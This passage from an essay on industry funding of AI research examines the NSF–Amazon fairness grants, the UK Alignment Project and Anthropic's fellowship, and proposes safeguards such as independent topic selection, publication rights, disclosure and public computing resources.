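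The support was also concentrated, with a tenth of the authors receiving 79% of it, measured in years of funding or collaboration. This is what one would expect if companies favour certain researchers. However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether companies changed researchers' priorities or selected people who already shared theirs. Companies might also approach scientists because they are prominent.

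A funder could separate the two explanations by following applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one. The groups should be similar at the start, so if the winners later moved towards the sponsor's topics and the losers did not, the money would be the likely cause. None of these studies of AI or social media research made that comparison.

### Fairness research paid for by Amazon

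The US National Science Foundation is the main public funder of computer science at American universities. In 2019 it began a programme with Amazon on fairness in AI, with each promising $10 million over three years. At the time, Amazon was disputing a study by Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, which had found that the company's facial recognition software was worse than competitors' at identifying the gender of women and people with darker skin.

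The idea for joint grants on AI fairness grew out of conversations between NSF and Amazon that began more than a year before the first grants, according to NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*. NSF published the call for proposals under both names, and the call doesn't distinguish Amazon's suggestions from NSF's. The topics included transparency, accountability and ways to detect bias. Each project had to be led by a computer scientist and show "computational innovation". The call also included a promise that the research would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems".

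These conditions favour questions such as how to build a better algorithm for ranking applicants over questions such as whether employers should use such software at all. But the list was open-ended and invited some work that a supplier might find inconvenient, such as proofs that certain definitions of fairness contradict each other.

NSF alone chose the winners. Amazon could not take part in the peer review, watch it or read the proposals, and received only summary figures such as the number of applications. After the selection, Amazon signed a separate agreement with each winning team to cover Amazon's share of the money. It could ask for reports and meetings, but the teams were not to give it confidential information. Amazon's researchers could advise a project only if the team agreed, and nobody had to use Amazon's products. The teams had to publish all their results promptly, though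 they could delay publication to apply for patents, and had to give both funders a free licence to any inventions.

Critics objected to the arrangement more than to any particular clause. Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington said that Amazon was "piggybacking" on NSF's respected peer review. Government Technology's *Amazon's Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows* reports that he also pointed out that researchers who refused Amazon's money to avoid a conflict of interest would have to stay out of a public programme designed for their field. This second objection is more serious, because the people most likely to stay away are those who study Amazon critically, and the programme could lose their questions before any reviewer saw a proposal.

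Weber was also concerned that Amazon would learn who had applied, but the call allowed Amazon to know only the number of applicants and the names of the winners. Amazon did get regular contact with the winners. Each team had to attend two meetings a year, and an NSF spokesman confirmed that one of them would take place at Amazon.

The legal scholar Yochai Benkler made a broader argument in *Nature*, excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019). He accepts that companies' input is essential but argues that they must not keep the power "to frame research on how their systems impact society". NSF replied that Amazon had no role in the selection and that the results would be open to everyone, according to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019). That reply addresses worries about favouritism or secrecy, but not Benkler's concern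 about who defines the questions.

The programme made 21 grants in its first two rounds and announced 13 more in 2022, according to Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon*. Some grants went to subjects with no obvious benefit to Amazon, such as racial disparities in health care. The rules protected selection and publication well and left the design to the researchers, but Amazon had a say in the topic. Finding out whether its input made a difference would require the early drafts of the call.

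### Who sets the priorities in AI safety funds

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research. Its backers include governments, charities and four large technology companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division. By early 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

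More than 800 teams applied in the first round. The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 and helped them improve their plans, then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects received money. A separate group of expert advisers guides the fund's "direction and research focus", according to the institute. Most are academics, but they can have other interests. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation that won one of the first grants. A public rule on when advisers must stand aside would help, although neither fact shows that anyone acted improperly, particularly as other people assessed the proposals.

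Companies can also run a programme on their own. In late 2024 Anthropic announced a fellowship for outside safety researchers, and the first group started in 2025. The company asked them to work on projects that matched its own research priorities, with the aim of publishing the results.

| Programme | Who sets the topics | Who chooses the winners | Company share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF and Amazon | Both, in a joint call | NSF | About half |
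| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute, with expert advisers | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | At least a fifth |
| Anthropic's fellowship | Anthropic | Anthropic | All |

The Alignment Project gives its company backers the least formal control over topics, but companies can still influence what gets studied by choosing which fund to support. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to a programme on alignment, which its own staff also study. It seems less likely to give the same sum to research on whether employers should stop using chatbots to screen applicants. Backers also have some choice within the fund, because they may consider paying for projects above the normal grant limit of £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*.

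### The case for taking the money

Supporters argue that companies pay for important work that would otherwise not happen. Bill Howe, also of the University of Washington, welcomed the Amazon programme as the first to focus expressly on fairness in AI. When the Alignment Project began, DIGIT reported that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK institute, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". Irving was promoting the fund, but the demand for grants supports his claim. Only about 7% of applicants got one in the first round, so some good projects probably went unfunded.

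Public money is also getting harder to win. NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, and the success rate of applications fell from 26% to 19%, according to Allen and Taufer. Many researchers who turn down a company grant may therefore get no grant at all.

Companies also have models, data and engineers that universities lack. A researcher with four chips cannot train a leading model or, without a developer's help, find out how millions of people use one. NSF argues that researchers with access to these resources can draw better conclusions about where systems fail. Companies' publications don't suggest indifference to safety either. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'.

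This is a good case for accepting company money and access, but a weaker one for letting the company choose the question. If a topic is neglected because universities can't afford to study it, money not tied to a topic would help just as much. The exception is a problem only the company knows about. For example, an engineer who sees in the user logs that a hiring tool fails on foreign qualifications can suggest a study no academic would have thought of.

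### Remedies for each point

Pooling money from several sponsors makes researchers less dependent on any one of them. If OpenAI left the Alignment Project, £21.4 million would remain. Drug trials offer some support for sharing costs. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. But the difference may arise because companies shared the cost of testing drugs they were less sure of. Pooling also does little about a preference all the sponsors share, and AI developers may all prefer research on models to research on their customers' conduct.

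Independent topic selection deals with this directly. VentureBeat reported Weber's proposal that Amazon simply give its money to NSF. Companies might then give less, since they could no longer direct the money. As a compromise, they could suggest topics in public, alongside trade unions and consumer groups, and an independent panel could make the list. The company with the failing hiring tool could still raise the problem, and outsiders could see which suggestions the panel had taken up.

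Publication rights are the easiest protection to write into a contract. The Amazon programme had them, and a fixed limit on delays would allow for a company that wants time to fix a fault. Readers also need to know who paid. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that, of the 227 social media papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules would have required them to disclose. Disclosure also helps a standards committee judge research that a company promotes, but the committee has to search the literature itself to find the nine unwelcome studies that the company left out of its email.

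Public computing power would let more researchers work without a company's permission. The type of computing support also seems to affect which models researchers use. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers with cloud credits from companies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than comparable papers to use models that anyone can download, while papers with donated hardware or time on shared supercomputers were 1.1 points more likely to use them. A likely reason is that researchers can spend credits only on one company's platform. The evidence is thin, because only 940 papers had credits and the difference for those papers was no longer significant among papers with complete data on authors' countries. Still, the Alignment Project, which planned to offer up to £5 million in cloud credits, has reason to check which models its researchers use.

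The United States has tested a public alternative, the National AI Research Resource. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, and in September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre. The resource will struggle to keep up with industry, because the computing power used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, which would be a 64-fold increase over the length of the pilot. Shared resources also tend to go to those who already have the most. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up 71% of the users of national computing resources.

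However, many questions about AI's effects on people take little computing power to answer. The researcher who wanted to study rejected applicants could do the analysis on a laptop, but would need a grant for that question and access to employers' records.
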